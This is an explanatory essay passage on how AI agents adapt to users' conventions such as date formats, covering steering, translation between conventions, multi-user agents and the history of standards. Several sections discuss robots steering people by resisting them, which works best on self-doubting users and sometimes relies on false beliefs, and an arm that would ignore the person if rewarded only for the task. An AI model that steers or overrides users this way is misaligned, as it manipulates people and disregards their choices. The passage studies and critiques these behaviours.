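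Clarifying questions also make people check the answers less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions with an assistant that either did or did not ask clarifying questions. The questions made people feel better understood and more satisfied, but people also spent less time checking the assistant's answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to miss mistakes on points the assistant had asked about.

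A user who has just told an agent that they put the day first may be less likely to notice if the agent puts the month first anyway. The value-of-information rule assumes the agent acts correctly on the answer. If it sometimes doesn't, asking is worth less than the rule implies, and the agent should repeat the date in words so the user can check it.

### Asking a user to switch

An agent can also propose a different convention in words, which avoids the mismatched first round. If the user agrees with probability c, and the request burdens them by r, the average gain over T rounds is 0.5cT − r. For three rounds and a 60% chance of agreement, the gain is 0.9 − r, so asking can be worthwhile even where steering never is.

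*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) compared speech with action in the table task. All the robots began by turning the table the better way, and some could also speak if the person resisted. The experiment had 151 participants, and a follow-up with 52 more tried a bolder claim.

| What the robot could do | People who switched |
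|---|---|
| Act only | 60% |
| Say "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| Say "I know the best way of doing the task" | 90% |
| Say "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |

The request worked significantly better than only acting or saying "I think I know the best way", and people trusted the robot that made the request about as much as the one that only acted. Saying "I think I know the best way" did not work significantly better than only acting, and a bolder version of the claim did not work significantly better than the first. Many people didn't believe either claim. One participant said the robot "thinks that he knows better than me".

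The participants had no way to check these claims. The researchers suggest that a more specific reason, such as the robot being unable to see the door, might work better. An assistant encouraging a user to write dates as "2026-03-04" could likewise point out that files named this way sort in chronological order, which the user can check.

The 100% figure probably overstates how readily people would change their habits. It includes people who switched before the robot said anything, and people lose nothing by turning a table the other way in an online task. Someone who has written dates one way for forty years would lose more by switching.

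### Agreements made in advance

People often settle such questions before the work begins. Bridge partners agree on what their bids will mean, and in tournaments they list the main agreements on a convention card that their opponents may read. Browsers send websites a ranked list of the user's preferred languages. Many coding agents start by reading an instruction file in the project's folder, which might set the indentation style or date format.

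Such a declaration takes the user some effort once and then applies in every later case. If setting a date format takes as much effort as putting up with one wrong date, the benefit exceeds the effort by the fourth date. This assumes that the assistant has no other evidence and that each question would have been worth 0.3 of a wrong date.

A declaration may still be weaker evidence than it seems. A browser set to British English suggests that the user writes dates with the day first, but the setting concerns language, and the user may never have chosen it. A date the user has written is better evidence of the order they use.

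Some conventions are also hard to write down, and in the Hanabi challenge a written description was not enough for DeepSeek-R1 to play well. A user can state a date order in one line but not a team's writing style, so an agent told only to "write the way our team writes" still has to learn from examples.

### Is steering manipulation?

An agent that steers makes the user's usual way of working fail and lets them draw their own conclusions. In the table experiment, people were told that they and the robot had tried to turn the table in different directions, but not that the robot would give way if they insisted. Some people who adapted thought the robot couldn't move backwards, though it could. People who started with more trust in the robot and less confidence in themselves were more likely to adapt. These findings support the objection that steering is manipulative, since it works best on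 people who doubt themselves and sometimes relies on a false belief.

The case for steering is that users can be wrong about how to reach their own goals, and an agent that always deferred would let them fail. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, by Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, mentions a person who guides a robot arm into an unstable grasp, or who stacks something heavy on something fragile. Nikolaidis argues in his doctoral thesis, *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), that robots with access to a lot of information should actively guide people towards better ways of working.

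Telling people that the agent may steer them might answer part of the objection. In the robot-arm study, 51 people used a joystick to clear two bottles off a table. The researchers warned those whose robot could adapt that it had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. Nine of the 16 people with the steering robot eventually guided it to the bottle they hadn't chosen at first. Of the 17 people whose robot always followed them, only two changed bottles at any point. People didn't trust the steering robot significantly less than the obedient one, and they trusted it more than one that never gave way.

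So steering still works after a warning, but this warning didn't reveal which bottle the robot favoured or that it would give in to someone who insisted. A fuller announcement would probably lower α, because people in the hallway held out once they had learned that the robot would yield. Steering is hard to defend if it works only while users don't know they can refuse. An agent that tells users they can refuse is in effect making a request, and requests worked better in the table task.

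An announcement doesn't settle who decides which convention is better. In the robot-arm study, the researchers defined the better bottle as the one the participant hadn't picked, and gave it 11 points instead of 10. They defined the better side in the hallway task in much the same way, and 48% of the 65 people who did only that task still changed sides. People will follow a robot to a convention that is no better for them, so a high rate of switching isn't evidence that the agent was right.

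Developers also decide how much a user's resistance counts. The table-turning robot needs the person's help, so it gains nothing by ignoring them. The robot arm could reach either bottle by itself, and Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that it would disregard the person altogether if it were rewarded only for the task. They prevented this by penalising the arm whenever it acted against the person's apparent goal. In his thesis, Nikolaidis reports that the arm's behaviour is particularly sensitive to the size of this penalty. Like the arm, an assistant that writes documents or makes payments on its own can complete its task without the user's cooperation.

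The 0.5 points that justify steering should therefore be a gain to the user, after subtracting whatever the user loses by switching. Any money a company saves by having all its users write dates the same way doesn't count. A format that suits the assistant may also inconvenience the user's colleagues, and an agent that steers millions of people the same way affects whole groups as well as individuals. If the user can't easily see the benefit or switch back, the agent should ask first.

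The agent should also remember each user's answer between sessions, or it would keep trying to steer people who have already refused. If only 13% of them will switch, as in the repeated table task, another attempt needs at least 17 more rounds to be worthwhile, even before counting the annoyance.

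## What should an agent do when its users must also coordinate with one another?

An agent can follow every user's convention correctly and still cause mistakes once the users combine their work. Suppose an American and a British colleague each ask the agent about a delivery on 4 March. It writes "03/04" to the American and "04/03" to the Briton, and both understand. When they paste their dates into one spreadsheet, the same day appears in two forms, and nothing shows who entered which.

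In the date example, 70% of users are A users, who put the month first, and 30% are B users. If an assistant writes each entry in a shared file in its user's own convention, and both users and readers come at random from this population, a reader's convention matches an entry's with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If the assistant wrote the month first for everyone, the probability would be 0.7. So the assistant that scores 1 with every user in private produces a worse file than one that ignores the preferences of 30% of them. The uniform file is also easier to repair, since one note at the top can explain every date.

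Only 132 of the 365 dates in an ordinary year can be misread this way, since in the others the day is above 12 or equals the month. The problem is harder to notice because most of the column looks fine.

### Storing one form and displaying another

Software engineers usually solve this by separating what a program stores from what it displays. The program stores each date once in an unambiguous form, such as 2026-03-04, and shows it to each person in their own order. Calendar programs often do the same with meeting times, which they store in universal time and display in each participant's local time. With ten formats, translating each one to and from a stored form takes 20 translation rules, compared with 90 for translating each one directly into every other.

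The program still has to read the date correctly when someone enters it. If it takes a Briton's "03/04" to mean 4 March, it will show everyone the same wrong day in their preferred format, and nobody will see a discrepancy. Vouros (2015), in *The Emergence of Norms via Contextual Agreements in Open Societies*, describes a similar problem among software agents that schedule tasks together. One agent calls two periods of the day P1 and P2, while its team's coordinator calls them X1 and X2. They can't carry out the task together if they agree on the wrong pairing of names. Even with the right pairing, they may prefer different periods, and translating the names can't resolve that disagreement.

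The program also has to control what each person sees. Once someone copies a displayed date into an email, it no longer adjusts to the reader. An assistant can guard against misreadings by writing the month as a word in anything people are likely to copy.

Personal display is impossible when everyone shares one physical outcome, as drivers do on a road. It also fails in most live conversations, because everybody hears the same words. Even colleagues looking at their own screens may say "the 03/04 delivery" and mean different ones.

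In a shared codebase, only some conventions need to be the same for everyone. An editor can display tabs at whatever width each programmer likes, and a formatting tool can change the layout automatically. But programmers search for functions by name and use those names when they talk to each other. If an assistant followed each programmer's naming habits, the project would end up with several naming styles, and everyone would have to remember which part used which. The team therefore needs one standard for names, even if no member's preferred style is better than the others.

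### The agent as a converter

An assistant that handles people's messages to one another can translate between their conventions. An assistant that does this is a converter, the term for anything that lets users of different conventions work together without either side changing.

Suppose each person repeatedly meets someone drawn at random from the 70/30 population, and a match is worth 1 and a mismatch 0. Without the agent, an A user averages 0.7 and a B user 0.3, so a B user gains 0.4 per meeting by switching to A. Now suppose the agent translates whenever two people's conventions differ, at a cost of t to each of them in delays and occasional errors. The averages become:

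A user: 0.7 + 0.3(1 − t) = 1 − 0.3t

B user: 0.3 + 0.7(1 − t) = 1 − 0.7t

A person who uses B now gains only 0.4t by switching to A. If t is 0.1, A users average 0.97, B users average 0.93, and the gain from switching is 0.04.

Both conventions survive because people lose something when they leave a familiar convention, a loss economists call a switching cost. Without it, even a gain of 0.04 points per meeting would make B users switch, and each one who switched would give the rest more reason to follow. Over 100 meetings, a B user would gain 40 points by switching without the agent and 4 points with it. Someone who would lose 10 points by switching would therefore switch only if there were no agent.

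The agent also makes its users dependent on it. If the provider withdraws the agent, a B user's average score falls from 0.93 to 0.3 and an A user's from 0.97 to 0.7. If the B users had already switched to A, everyone would still score 1.

These figures depend on people meeting at random. If half of B users' meetings were with other B users and the rest were at random, 65% of their partners would follow B, and they would have no reason to switch even without an agent. *The coexistence of conventions* (Sugden, 1995) similarly shows that two conventions can persist in different regions of a "social space" if that space is uneven in certain ways.

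### When translation delays a useful standard

Translation does harm if it stops people from switching to a common standard that would be better for the group. With t at 0.1, the population averages 95.8 points per person over 100 meetings. If all B users switched, the average would be 100 minus 0.3 times the points each of them gave up to switch. The group is therefore better off with one standard if each B user gives up fewer than 14 points. But the first B user to switch gains only 4 points in return, and has no reason to count what other people gain.

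| Cost of switching, per B user | Without the agent | With the agent | Effect of the agent on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | B users switch | B users switch | None in the long run |
| 4 to 14 | B users switch | Both conventions survive | Harmful |
| 14 to 40 | B users switch | Both conventions survive | Helpful |
| Above 40 | Both survive, average 58 | Both survive, average 95.8 | Very helpful |

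In the second row, the group loses at most 3 points per person because of the agent. The loss can be larger with a worse translator. If t is 0.5, the translation is still good enough to keep B users from switching whenever they would give up more than 20 points to do so, and the group can then lose up to 15 points per person compared with a common standard.

Economists have found the same danger in markets. *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces* (Farrell and Saloner, 1992) analyses which technologies people adopt when converters make rival products partly compatible. Markets without converters often work badly, but the paper finds that converters can make matters worse. *The Provision of (Two-Way) Converters in the Transition Process* (Choi, 1993) explains that users in Farrell and Saloner's model want both variety and compatibility, and that converters can leave them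 with less compatibility than they would have without converters. The model covers a single moment, so it doesn't show how the balance changes as one group grows.

In Choi's model, everyone uses an old technology until a better one appears, after which all newcomers choose the new one. The old users can't afford to replace what they have, but either group can buy converters that benefit both. Each group would rather the other paid. When the old users do buy, they wait twice as long as would be best for everyone, because they count only their own benefit. If there are enough old users, newcomers pay for all the converters, even after the new technology has become more popular. The exact factor of two depends on Choi's assumptions that newcomers arrive at a steady rate and that benefits grow in proportion to the number of users.

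The same thing would happen if B users had to buy the translating agent themselves. Each would consider only their own benefit of 0.63 per meeting (0.7 × 0.9) and ignore the equal benefit to the people they meet. An employer who buys one assistant for the whole office has reason to count both benefits.

The provider's interests also matter. Farrell and Saloner found that the only supplier of one of the technologies may gain by making conversion costly. But *Compatibility and Proprietary Standards* describes a model in which an established firm and a new rival agree to sell converters cheaply, because converters soften price competition between them. That agreement breaks down if network effects, the gains to each user from others using the same convention, are very large.

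### When one convention is better

Now suppose B is the better convention, with a match on B worth 1.5 and a match on A worth 1, as in the earlier discussion of steering. Without translation, A users average 0.7 and B users 0.45, so B users gain by switching to A. If the agent makes every mismatch worth 0.9, A users average 0.97 and B users 1.08. A users then gain by switching to B, and B can take over.

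This happens because translation lowers the critical mass, which is the share of a group that must hold to a convention before the rest change over. Translation reduces the share B needs from 40% of the population to about 14%. A person who switches early can still communicate with everyone who hasn't.

The best-known historical case is the American electricity industry between 1890 and 1910, when some systems used direct current and others alternating current. *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux* (David and Bunn, 1991; first published in English in 1988) uses the term "gateway technology" for a device that connects parts of a network that would otherwise be isolated. Its main example is the rotary converter, which turned one kind of current into the other, so companies could supply existing direct-current equipment from alternating-current power stations.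 Alternating current then expanded and drove out direct current.

More recent evidence comes from flash memory cards, which came in several incompatible formats. Liu et al. conclude that converters weaken network effects and so help producers of less popular formats. That is good for users if the less popular format is better, but it also helps inferior formats survive.

### People who use two conventions

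People can also translate for themselves by learning both conventions. *Non-Exclusive Conventions and Social Coordination* (Goyal and Janssen, 1997) studies what happens when they can do so at an extra cost, c. In its example, 100 researchers stand in a line and choose between two electronic networks. Ten at one end start on the better network and the other 90 on the safer one. Two users of the better network score 10 each, and two users of the safer one score 8 each. When users of different networks meet, the one on the better network scores 4 and the one on the safer network scores 7. Someone who is equally likely to meet either kind of user therefore averages 7 on the better network and 7.5 on the safer one.

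Each researcher deals only with the two nearest people on each side, and in each period makes the choice that would have been best against everyone's last choices. The outcome depends on c:

- If c is below 0.5, people at the boundary subscribe to both networks. Those with enough neighbours on the better network then drop the safer one. The boundary moves along the line until everyone is on the better network.
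- If c is 1, the two researchers at the boundary keep both subscriptions, nobody else changes, and both networks survive.
- If c is above 2, nobody pays for both, and the safer network takes over.

When all the researchers meet at random, the two networks can't coexist for long. In the same example, everyone ends up on the better network if c is below about 0.3 and on the safer one if it is higher. The starting numbers also matter more. If 90 researchers start on the better network, everyone ends up on it whatever the value of c.

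*The role of compatibility in the diffusion of technologies through social networks* (Immorlica, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2007) examines when a new technology can spread through a network of people who use an old one. In some cases, the old technology survives only if using both is neither too easy nor too difficult. *Cascading Behavior in Networks* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2010) explains why, using an example of people in a line who each deal with one neighbour on either side. Neighbours get a payoff of 1 if they both use the old technology, 1.5 if they both use the new one, and nothing if they use different ones.

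Someone between a user of the new technology and a user of the old one scores 1.5 with the new one, 1 with the old one and 2.5 − c with both. If c is above 1, that person switches to the new technology, and so does everyone after them. If c is below 1, that person adopts both. The next person can then reach both neighbours with the old technology, and scores 2 by keeping it or 2.5 − c by adopting both. So if c is between 0.5 and 1, the spread stops at the first person who uses both, and everyone beyond them keeps the worse technology. If c is below 0.5, people down the line adopt both one after another, and those behind the front drop the old technology.

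The two models give different results at high costs because they assume different payoffs for mismatches. In Goyal and Janssen's example, a mismatch hurts users of the better network more, so the safer network wins when using both is too costly for everyone. In the line with one neighbour on either side, a mismatch is equally bad for both users, so the better technology is also the safer choice. *Contagion and Uninvadability in Social Networks with Bilingual Option* (Oyama and Takahashi, 2010) extends the analysis to networks of any shape, for cases where one convention is better and the other safer. The better convention can spread from a small group when the cost of using both is low, and the safer one can when the cost is high. For some payoffs, either can spread at intermediate costs, depending on who is connected to whom.

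An agent that translates can remove the buffer. In the line example, if translation makes the payoff from a mismatch 0.5, the new technology spreads however burdensome it is to use both, because people lose less by differing from a neighbour.

But a person who has learned both conventions can drop the old one as soon as it is no longer useful, and in these models a common standard often emerges this way. Someone whose agent translates everything may never learn the other convention, so switching stays as hard as it was. The agent can make switching easier by showing the original next to the translation, at least for users who want to learn the other convention.

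### Agents with several users at once

An assistant in a group chat has to keep track of who wants what, and the usual format for language models makes this difficult. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that developers train models on conversations with a single user. None of the interfaces they tested offered separate roles for different people, so they had to put everyone's messages under one user role and label each with its sender.

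The study tested 26 models on three tasks with invented employees. In the first, a model received several requests at once and had to decide which to follow. For example, a chief executive might order a project stopped while an engineer asks to continue it. The correct answer put company interests and security first and gave priority to the higher-ranking person when requests conflicted. On a 100-point score that penalises both accepting a wrong request and refusing a right one, GPT-5.2 got 57, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 got 97. Conflict also made models worse at carrying out the requests. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was 94% when users agreed and 87% when they didn't, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86% to 62%.

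In the second task, the model had to protect information that only some users were allowed to see. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing, but it scored only 60 for helping people who were entitled to the information. An assistant that remembers each person's habits also risks leaking private information, since a convention it learned in a private chat may reveal something when used in a shared one.

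The third task was to schedule a meeting, and the best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded 80% of the time. Its success rate was 85% when participants gave all of their availability at first and 75% when they held some back. Models generally did worse with larger groups. Llama 3 70B, an older model, often chose a time before asking everyone. An assistant makes the same mistake if it chooses a date format for a team after hearing from one member. Another model simulated the users in the last two tasks, and scheduling success depended on which model was used.

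Yang and colleagues describe the agent's general problem as choosing the action a that maximises a weighted sum of the users' interests, within rules about authority and privacy:

Σ_i w_i · U_i(a)

Here U_i is how well the action serves user i, and w_i is how much that user counts. Suppose seven A users and three B users share a document. With equal weights, writing the month first scores 7, writing the day first scores 3, and writing "4 March" scores 9.5. If one of the B users is the boss and counts as ten people, the scores are 7, 12 and about 18. The neutral form, "4 March", scores highest unless one group has more than 95% of the total weight, so the agent rarely has to decide whose date format matters most. It must decide when no neutral form exists, as with the names in a codebase.

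Rank is a poor guide in those cases. A chief executive can halt a project, but that doesn't make their naming habits suitable for code that other people maintain. Yang and colleagues say the ranking in their tests is not a recommendation. They would base authority on ownership, delegation or consent, and let users contest the assistant's decisions. In a shared codebase, this means the assistant follows the standard the project's owners have chosen, even if the programmer instructing it prefers another. It can tell that programmer why it isn't using their style and suggest raising a change with the team.

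Some agents also deal with people who are not their users. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) gives the example of voice agents in the Qwen app and Honor's YOYO assistant, which phone restaurants and make appointments for people. It argues that such an agent should serve the person who sent it, not follow the usual instinct to help whoever is speaking. But following the other party's conventions often serves the user best. An agent booking a London restaurant for an American should tell the restaurant "Wednesday the fourth of March" and then report the date to the user in the form they use. It should not accept a worse table or a different evening just because the restaurant would prefer it.

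## What does the history of standards show about imposing a convention?

When a group needs one standard, as a team does for the names in its codebase, somebody has to get people to change. An AI company could try to impose a convention by having its agent use it with everyone. Governments and industries imposed conventions long before AI agents existed, and economists have studied when imposing one works better than negotiating.

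### Why a group can keep a worse standard

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes several sources of network effects, in which each user gains when others choose the same thing. A telephone is more useful when more people have one. A popular computer attracts more software, and a common make of car is easier to get repaired. A date format likewise becomes more useful as more people can read it and more programs accept it.

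In their model, a buyer is willing to pay r + v(y) for a product, where r is what the product is worth to that buyer on its own and v(y) is the extra value of sharing it with y other users. Buyers have to choose before they know how many others will join, so they rely on their expectations. If they expect one product to dominate, they will pay more for it, and it then dominates. With different expectations, several products could have shared the same market.

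Network effects can also keep a group on a worse convention. Suppose ten colleagues each exchange one dated message a week with each of the other nine. Each exchange gives both people 1 point if they both use the old format, 1.5 if they both use a new one, and 0 if their formats differ. Each person scores 9 a week if everyone uses the old format and 13.5 if everyone uses the new one, but the first person to switch scores 0. Switching immediately raises a person's score only if at least four of the other nine have already switched. With four, the new format gives 6 points and the old one 5.

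If one person switches each week for four weeks and the other six follow in the fifth, the first to switch scores 9 points over those four weeks instead of 36, while the six who wait each score 26. The first person then needs six weeks on the new format to make up the loss, and the six who waited need just over two. Each person would therefore rather someone else went first, even though everyone would benefit from the change.

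Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, call the resulting failure to change excess inertia. It can arise when a change has to be gradual, because early adopters then bear most of the temporary incompatibility. Uncertainty makes it worse. In their earlier model, from *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), firms switch if they know they all prefer a new standard, because the first can count on the rest to follow. But firms that are unsure of one another's preferences may all keep the old standard.

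The opposite failure is excess momentum, in which a group rushes to a new standard and leaves behind those who can't follow. Suppose two of the ten colleagues depend on software that accepts only the old format. If the other eight switch, each scores 10.5 a week instead of 9, a total gain of 12. The two left behind score 1 each instead of 9, a total loss of 16. The group is worse off by 4 a week, yet none of the eight would gain by going back alone.

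### Committees and first movers

People who all want a common standard may still disagree about which one. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares three ways of settling this. In a committee, the parties negotiate before anyone makes an irrevocable choice. In a market, they don't talk, and they coordinate only if one commits first and the others follow. In a mixture of the two, the parties negotiate, but any of them may commit at any time.

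A committee is slower than letting the parties commit on their own, but it is more likely to produce a common standard and does better overall, even when delay is harmful. Letting the parties also commit on their own while the committee negotiates improves the result further. The more coordination matters compared with the disagreement, the more this combination works like a pure committee.

A small example shows why a faster process can be less likely to produce agreement. Two companies want to share a date format, but each prefers its own. Agreement is worth 2 to the company whose format wins and 1 to the other, and incompatible formats are worth 0 to both. Each round of delay reduces these values by 10%. In the committee, each company insists or gives way in every round, and they toss a coin if both give way. In the market, each company commits to its own format or waits, and if both commit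 at once, they stay incompatible permanently. The table shows the results when each company chooses at random, using odds that neither could gain by changing alone.

| | Committee | Market |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of rounds | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Chance of a common format | 100% | 63% |
| Average value to each company | 1.05 | 0.92 |

The committee takes so long because each company insists 90% of the time, hoping that the other will give in. Both would do better to toss a coin at the start, which would be worth 1.5 to each on average. Farrell and Simcoe (2009) found that an immediate random choice can beat a long negotiation, but it can also do worse, because in their model delay helps to select the better proposal. A neutral party who breaks deadlocks can improve on both methods, even without knowing which proposal is better.

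Real committees can be slow. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) studied the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Proposals submitted between 1993 and 2003 took an average of 774 days to become standards, while documents that went through the same process without becoming standards took an average of 595 days. Over the same period, companies' share of the participants grew by about 30 percentage points, and Simcoe estimates that this added eight months to a typical standard. Companies had more to gain from having their own technology chosen, so they held out longer.

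Someone with enough power can skip the negotiation and impose a standard. Farrell and Simcoe (2011) point out in *Four Paths to Compatibility* that this avoids deadlock, but that the result depends on who is in charge, since a dictator may be selfish or pick the wrong technology. They think governments can impose standards with little controversy where coordination matters a lot and there is little left to invent, such as which side of the road people drive on.

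### Sweden changes sides

In a 1955 referendum, 83% of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left. But people in the neighbouring countries drove on the right, and traffic across the border was growing. Most Swedish cars also had the steering wheel on the left, which put the driver next to the kerb with a poor view for overtaking. In May 1963, Parliament voted almost six to one to change sides, and the country switched at 5 a.m. on Sunday, 3 September 1967.

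Baldwin's *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, an account by an American transport official who was there, puts the cost of the switch at over 600 million kronor, then about $120 million. Slightly more than half went on converting buses and other vehicles, and about 40% on roads and traffic controls. The government recovered almost all of this through a special tax on vehicles between 1964 and 1967, although car owners also had to pay for new headlamps. Waiting made the switch much more expensive. The estimate was 16 million kronor in 1943 and 215 million in 1959.

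A national commission planned the details of Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. Workers painted the new road markings in white while drivers still followed the yellow ones, and put up many of the new signs in advance, under covers. The planners decided against letting drivers practise on the right beforehand because, in simulations, people who had tried it made more mistakes when they went back to driving on the left. On the day of the switch, traffic stopped for five hours in most of the country and for up to 28 in Stockholm. Nearly 150,000 volunteers then stood at crossings to help pedestrians.

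During the first two months, there were far fewer fatal accidents than usual for the time of year, but about the average number of accidents overall. Temporary speed limits and extra caution probably helped. Popular Science reports that road deaths crept back up in later years. It also cites an estimate by the economist Felix Rösel that switching earlier could have saved more than 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966. If he is right, following the referendum result for so long did great harm.

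People's habits took longer to change than the roads. The average driver slipped back to the left at least once, and about twice as many pedestrians as before the switch looked the wrong way first. Public opinion changed faster, and nearly two months after the switch, 57% of people favoured it and 20% opposed it, though Baldwin allows that the supporters may only have been accepting the inevitable.

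### The South changes its railway gauge

In the early 1880s, almost all American railways outside the South had tracks 4 feet 8.5 inches wide or of another width that the same trains could use. Nearly 70% of Southern track was 5 feet wide. Each early railway's chief engineer had chosen a gauge when few people expected the lines to form a national network. Where the gauges met, workers had to lift each wagon off its wheels and onto another set. A wagon on mismatched wheels had to run slowly and could tip over on a curve.

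Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, explains why no Southern railway had much reason to convert alone. A line at the edge of the region would only have moved the break in gauge from one end of its track to the other, and one in the interior would have cut itself off from its neighbours. This is the problem of the ten colleagues, except that each railway also had to pay to rebuild its track.

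The railways could get around this problem because most of them belonged to a cartel that fixed freight prices. In July 1885, its members agreed to convert the following year, and in February 1886 they committed to a date. On 31 May and 1 June, workers narrowed 13,000 miles of track to 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the national standard for trains to run through. They had to move only one rail, by three inches. *The Days They Changed the Gauge* recounts that they had already hammered in spikes to mark its new position.

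Gross puts the total cost at $1.2 million or more, equivalent to about $31 million in 2019. One railway spent about 1.6 times what the breaks in gauge had been costing it directly each year, so it could expect to recover the money in under two years. On shorter routes, the railways' share of freight from the North rose from 40% to 56%, while steamships' share fell.

Customers gained less than the railways did. The cartel kept its prices the same, and the change did not measurably increase total freight on the routes Gross studied. He argues that the cartel may have made the conversion possible by giving the railways a place to agree on a date and letting them keep the savings. It stopped working this way after Congress banned such agreements in 1890.

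The South converted to the narrower gauge because the rest of the country already used it, not because it was technically better. Experts tend to prefer a wider track for its speed, stability and capacity.

### A date standard for machines

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, has recommended ways of writing dates in figures since 1971. In 1988 it merged five earlier standards into ISO 8601, which puts the year first, then the month, then the day, as in 2026-03-04. The introduction to ISO's *Data elements and interchange formats* (1988) acknowledges that countries had kept using different forms despite the earlier standards, and says the new standard is meant to eliminate the risk of misreading. ISO/TC 154's *ISO 8601-1:2019 standard* (2019) aims to "minimize" that risk.

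The format suits computers, partly because dates written this way sort chronologically even as plain text, as ISO explains. A guide on a NASA website recommends that software engineers and authors of web pages learn the standard. Every copy of a program follows the standard once the programmer has adopted it.

Most people have less reason to change. Someone who writes mainly to people in their own country is already understood, and software can convert stored dates into whatever order that person prefers. ISO can't compel anyone to use the format, and it never set a day for everyone to start. Many people therefore still write "03/04".

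### What the successful changes had in common

The Swedish and Southern changes differed from the date standard in several ways that could explain why people went along with them.

| | Sweden | Southern railways | ISO 8601 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people changed | One morning | Two days | Gradually, if at all |
| Who decided | Parliament | Members of a cartel | National standards bodies |
| Time to prepare | Over four years | About ten months | No deadline |
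| Who paid | Mostly vehicle owners, through a tax | The railways | Anyone who adopted it |
| Who gained most | Road users | The railways | People exchanging data |

A fixed day removes the penalty for going first. If the ten colleagues all switch on the same Monday, nobody loses a point through a mismatch. But each person has to believe that the others will switch that day, and authority helps create that belief. Swedish drivers could move to the right because they were confident that everyone else would too, and a suggestion from a motoring club would not have given them that confidence.

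Preparation reduced what each person had to do on the day, but it can be expensive. Swedish towns postponed some road improvements until after the change, and in Stockholm this delayed work made up 15–20% of the total cost.

The railways could expect to earn back what they spent on the change. Sweden spread the cost over all vehicle owners through a tax, so a bus company didn't have to pay the full bill for moving its doors. Neither change had everyone's consent. Swedish voters had rejected the switch twelve years earlier, and the steamship companies in the Southern cartel lost business to the railways.

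These are famous successes, so they can't show how often a change with the same features fails. It's also unclear which feature mattered most. ISO 8601 had no fixed changeover day and no authority behind it, but people could also manage without it. They could not ignore a difference in track gauge or in which side of the road to drive on.

### Is QWERTY a mistake?

Anyone who wants to impose a new standard has to show that the old one is worth replacing. The best-known dispute over this concerns the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that typists had been stuck with a poor layout since the nineteenth century. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments in which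 typists who switched to it became fast enough to repay the cost of their retraining within ten days.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was weak. They criticised the design of the Navy study and suspected that Dvorak had been involved in it. They put more trust in a 1956 government study, in which ten typists practised on his layout for four hours a day and took more than 25 days to regain their old speed. With further training, the typists improved less than a group that had stayed with QWERTY.

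Liebowitz and Margolis also made the broader claim, as Farrell and Simcoe summarise it, that markets will usually settle on the best available technology if the benefits of changing exceed the switching costs. Farrell and Simcoe don't think the general dispute is resolved. To settle it, researchers would need cases where chance gave an early lead to a technology clearly better or worse than its rival, and such cases are hard to find. Even if the better standard usually wins, people may adopt it later than they should.

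QWERTY now looks like a poor example of excess inertia. Anyone can change the keyboard layout in their own computer's settings, without waiting for an employer or a colleague, but few people do. This suggests the effort of relearning is now a bigger obstacle than the network effect. The Southern gauge is a clearer case, because the railways gained from changing together but would have gained little or nothing from changing alone.

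### How standards bodies earn acceptance

Most standards bodies can't force anyone to use their standards, so they rely on procedures that make people willing to adopt them, such as open participation. Any national body with an interest in a subject has the right to a seat on the ISO committee that deals with it. At the IETF, anyone can submit a draft to a working group.

Approval takes more than a bare majority. An ISO standard needs the support of at least 75% of the national bodies that vote. The chair of an IETF working group must judge whether there is "rough consensus", meaning support from well over half of the active participants. Simcoe quotes the American National Standards Institute's definition of consensus, which requires the group to consider every objection and try to resolve it, but doesn't require unanimity.

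People who lose the argument can also appeal. After an IETF working group agrees on a draft, its chair asks the group for final comments. A steering group then reviews the draft and asks the whole organisation for comments. If someone objects or appeals, the steering group can send the matter back to the working group.

Finally, the members can correct their mistakes. ISO revises its standards from time to time. The 1988 edition of ISO 8601, for example, let people shorten the year to two digits, so they could write 5 April 2003 as 03-04-05, which is at least as confusing as "03/04". ISO dropped these short forms in the 2004 edition. The IETF can also publish an experimental document without endorsing it, so that engineers can try an idea before anyone asks them to adopt it.

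Besides making people feel that they have had a say, these procedures give outsiders a reason to use a standard, because outsiders can expect the members of a standards body to use what they have agreed on. Farrell and Simcoe report some evidence for this effect, finding that other inventors cite a patent more often after a standards body endorses the technology it covers.

Some standards bodies are less open: they charge high fees, restrict membership to a few companies, or reveal little about how they reach decisions. But openness can slow decisions, because anyone who can object can also cause delay. Farrell and Simcoe mention several remedies, such as starting before companies have committed to rival designs, or standardising only the parts everyone can agree on.

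### Does the comparison hold for an AI agent?

A company can change the date format in every copy of its agent with one software update, like a railway that can move all its rails overnight. The company doesn't have to persuade thousands of separate owners to act on the same day.

Switching still takes users time. If 100 million people use the agent and each loses ten minutes to misread dates and corrections after the update, they lose nearly 17 million hours in total, none of which the company has to pay for. Sweden's government had to raise 600 million kronor before it could change the roads, so it had to consider whether the change was worth the money. A company that can impose a format with a small software edit has much less reason to consider whether the change is worthwhile.

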